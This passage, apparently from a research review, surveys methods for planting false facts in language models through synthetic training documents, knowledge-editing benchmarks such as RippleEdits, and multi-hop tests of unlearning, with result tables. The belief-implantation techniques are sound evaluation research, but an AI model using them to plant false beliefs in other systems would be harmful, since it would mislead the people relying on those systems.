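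Slocum and colleagues generated 40,000 documents each time but varied the number of different prompts used to write them. More variety hardly changed the answers to direct questions but greatly improved the results on generality. They conclude that varied documents make the model integrate the claim with its other knowledge. However, varied documents are also more likely to state the consequences used in the test, and the experiment does not separate these two explanations. A tester could separate them by listing the consequences, keeping half of them out of the description and the documents, and comparing the scores for the two halves. The tester would still need to search the documents for leaked answers, as described earlier, because the model that writes them may add the missing consequences.

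Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, avoid the problem in a different setting. They train a single model on documents about thousands of false facts, putting the relevant fact in a tag before each document. They then put a new fact in the tag and run the same three generality tests. The model has read no documents about the new fact, so it can't have learned the fact's consequences that way.

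A version of Qwen3-8B trained this way did nearly as well on causal implications and Fermi estimates as models trained on documents about the tested fact, except for events after the cutoff. It did worse on downstream tasks and under pressure. On simpler questions, its belief rate for new facts rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

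This is good evidence that a model can work out consequences not stated in its training documents. But the new fact is in the prompt, so the result does not show how much an ordinary model trained on documents recites. The new facts also came from the same generator as the training facts.

The belief rate measures more than whether a model uses a fact, because Sutradhar and Roger count a response as a failure if it names the prompt as the source of the fact, even if it applies the fact correctly. The original model nearly always named the source when it went along with a fact, which helps explain its low score. When they used reinforcement learning to reward the model for not naming the source, the belief rate rose further, but they warn that training against the belief rate makes it a less trustworthy measure.

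Training on documents may also change a model's stated views without affecting its behaviour. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis shifted a model's sentiment on closely related questions but not its behaviour on downstream tasks. This doesn't directly contradict the results for the cake claim, because a recipe needs an oven temperature, whereas a negative view of factory farming doesn't dictate one particular action.

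### RippleEdits: six kinds of consequence

RippleEdits, the benchmark by Cohen and colleagues, tests those consequences of an edit that have definite answers, and only some of its questions are fact chains. In its main example, the edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Criterion | What the question asks for | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Compositionality I | The profession of Prince's sibling | A chain with a first-hop edit |
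| Compositionality II | The sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records | A chain with a last-hop edit |
| Logical Generalization | Nicholas Carminowe's sibling | A consequence of the relation's logic |
| Subject Aliasing | The sibling of Prince Roger Nelson | Recall under another name |
| Preservation | A sibling of Prince other than Carminowe | An old answer that should remain correct |
| Relation Specificity | Prince's mother | A different fact that should not change |

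The benchmark has 4,000 edits, each with about 19 to 27 questions. Half of the edits are recent additions to Wikidata and half are false. Cohen and colleagues score only edits that the model can recall, and only questions whose original answers it knew.

The example of Prince's mother shows how hard it is to decide which facts an edit should leave unchanged. Cohen and colleagues say that a new sibling should not change who Prince's mother is, but they also describe a logical rule that siblings have the same mother. Under that rule, Prince could be given Carminowe's mother, or Carminowe could be given Prince's.

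The original results come from models such as GPT-2 XL and are now mainly of historical interest, but they show that a model can succeed on fact chains and still fail on other consequences of an injected fact.

| GPT-2 XL, average over the three parts of the benchmark | Chain, first-hop edit | Chain, last-hop edit | Logical consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 17.0% | 13.6% | 39.1% |
| ROME | 37.9% | 37.7% | 26.5% |
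| MEMIT | 35.3% | 39.1% | 29.0% |

MEND did best of the methods tested on logical consequences but worst on both kinds of chain, so a test using only fact chains would have ranked it last.

In a sample of 200 failures by LLaMA 7B after ROME edits, the model gave the original answer in 20.5%, avoided answering in 45% and produced something else in 34.5%. Counting only original answers would therefore miss most of these failures.

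In newer results from *SUIT* (2025), AlphaEdit scored 48% on Compositionality I, 0% on Compositionality II and 21% on Logical Generalization, with 100 edits to popular entities. The gap between the two Compositionality scores fits AlphaEdit's dependence on a named subject. *ChainEdit* (2025) and *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) combine the two Compositionality criteria into one "Reasoning" score, which would hide this gap. They also call Preservation "Forgetfulness", as the released data does.

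AlphaEdit scored 100% on Preservation in the same test, but this part of the benchmark averages only half a Preservation question per edit, so a hundred edits would provide about 50 before the filters remove any.

The filters also make methods harder to compare. As *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out, each method's scores cover only the edits it made successfully. A method that succeeds on 60 easy edits could score higher than one that succeeds on those and 40 harder ones. Comparing methods only on edits that all of them made successfully would be fairer.

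### Multi-hop questions after unlearning

Researchers also use multi-hop questions to check whether a model has lost a fact. Unlearning methods try to remove chosen knowledge, such as private or copyrighted information, without retraining the model from scratch. A correct answer to a multi-hop question that relies on the removed knowledge suggests that the removal failed. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, give the example of a model that no longer states Tom Cruise's nationality but can still name the continent his country is in.

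That answer alone does not prove that the model retains Cruise's nationality, because it could have linked him directly to North America or guessed. The precautions against shortcuts therefore matter here too, because a shortcut to the right answer makes the removal look less complete than it is.

Qian and colleagues test ordinary chains and five other structures, including questions that use an alias, apply a general rule or eliminate alternatives. They measure forgetting relative to the original model:

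Forget quality = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before)

If accuracy falls from 80% to 20%, forget quality is 75%. A negative value means accuracy rose. The table shows some of their results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Unlearning method | Direct question | Ordinary chain | Elimination | Reasoning back from a false consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0% | 82.8% | 33.3% | 88.6% |
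| Negative preference optimization | 71.9% | 60.6% | 31.4% | 26.8% |
| Task vector | 59.0% | 63.5% | 34.9% | 27.6% |
| PALU | 21.0% | 11.3% | 78.6% | 14.6% |
| RMU | 22.0% | 33.0% | 81.3% | 10.6% |
| Attention shifting | 5.8% | −16.3% | 71.0% | −43.9% |

Ordinary chains do not always reveal more retained knowledge than direct questions. Qian and colleagues tested three models with six methods, and forget quality was lower on chains in only 10 of the 18 comparisons. After gradient ascent, for example, Llama lost more accuracy on chains than on direct questions. But its forget quality was only 33.3% on elimination questions, so testing it with just chains and direct questions would have overestimated how much it had forgotten.

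The formula does not correct for guessing, which could matter for elimination questions because they narrow the possible answers. If a model answered 80% of these questions correctly before unlearning, then lost the fact completely but still guessed 40% correctly, its forget quality would be only 50%.

Damage to the model can also look like forgetting. PALU cut Llama's performance on a general reasoning benchmark to about half its original level. A model this damaged may fail a chained question because it can no longer combine facts, even if it still has the fact that the method was supposed to remove. Testing it on similar chains about facts it was meant to keep would help distinguish damage from forgetting.
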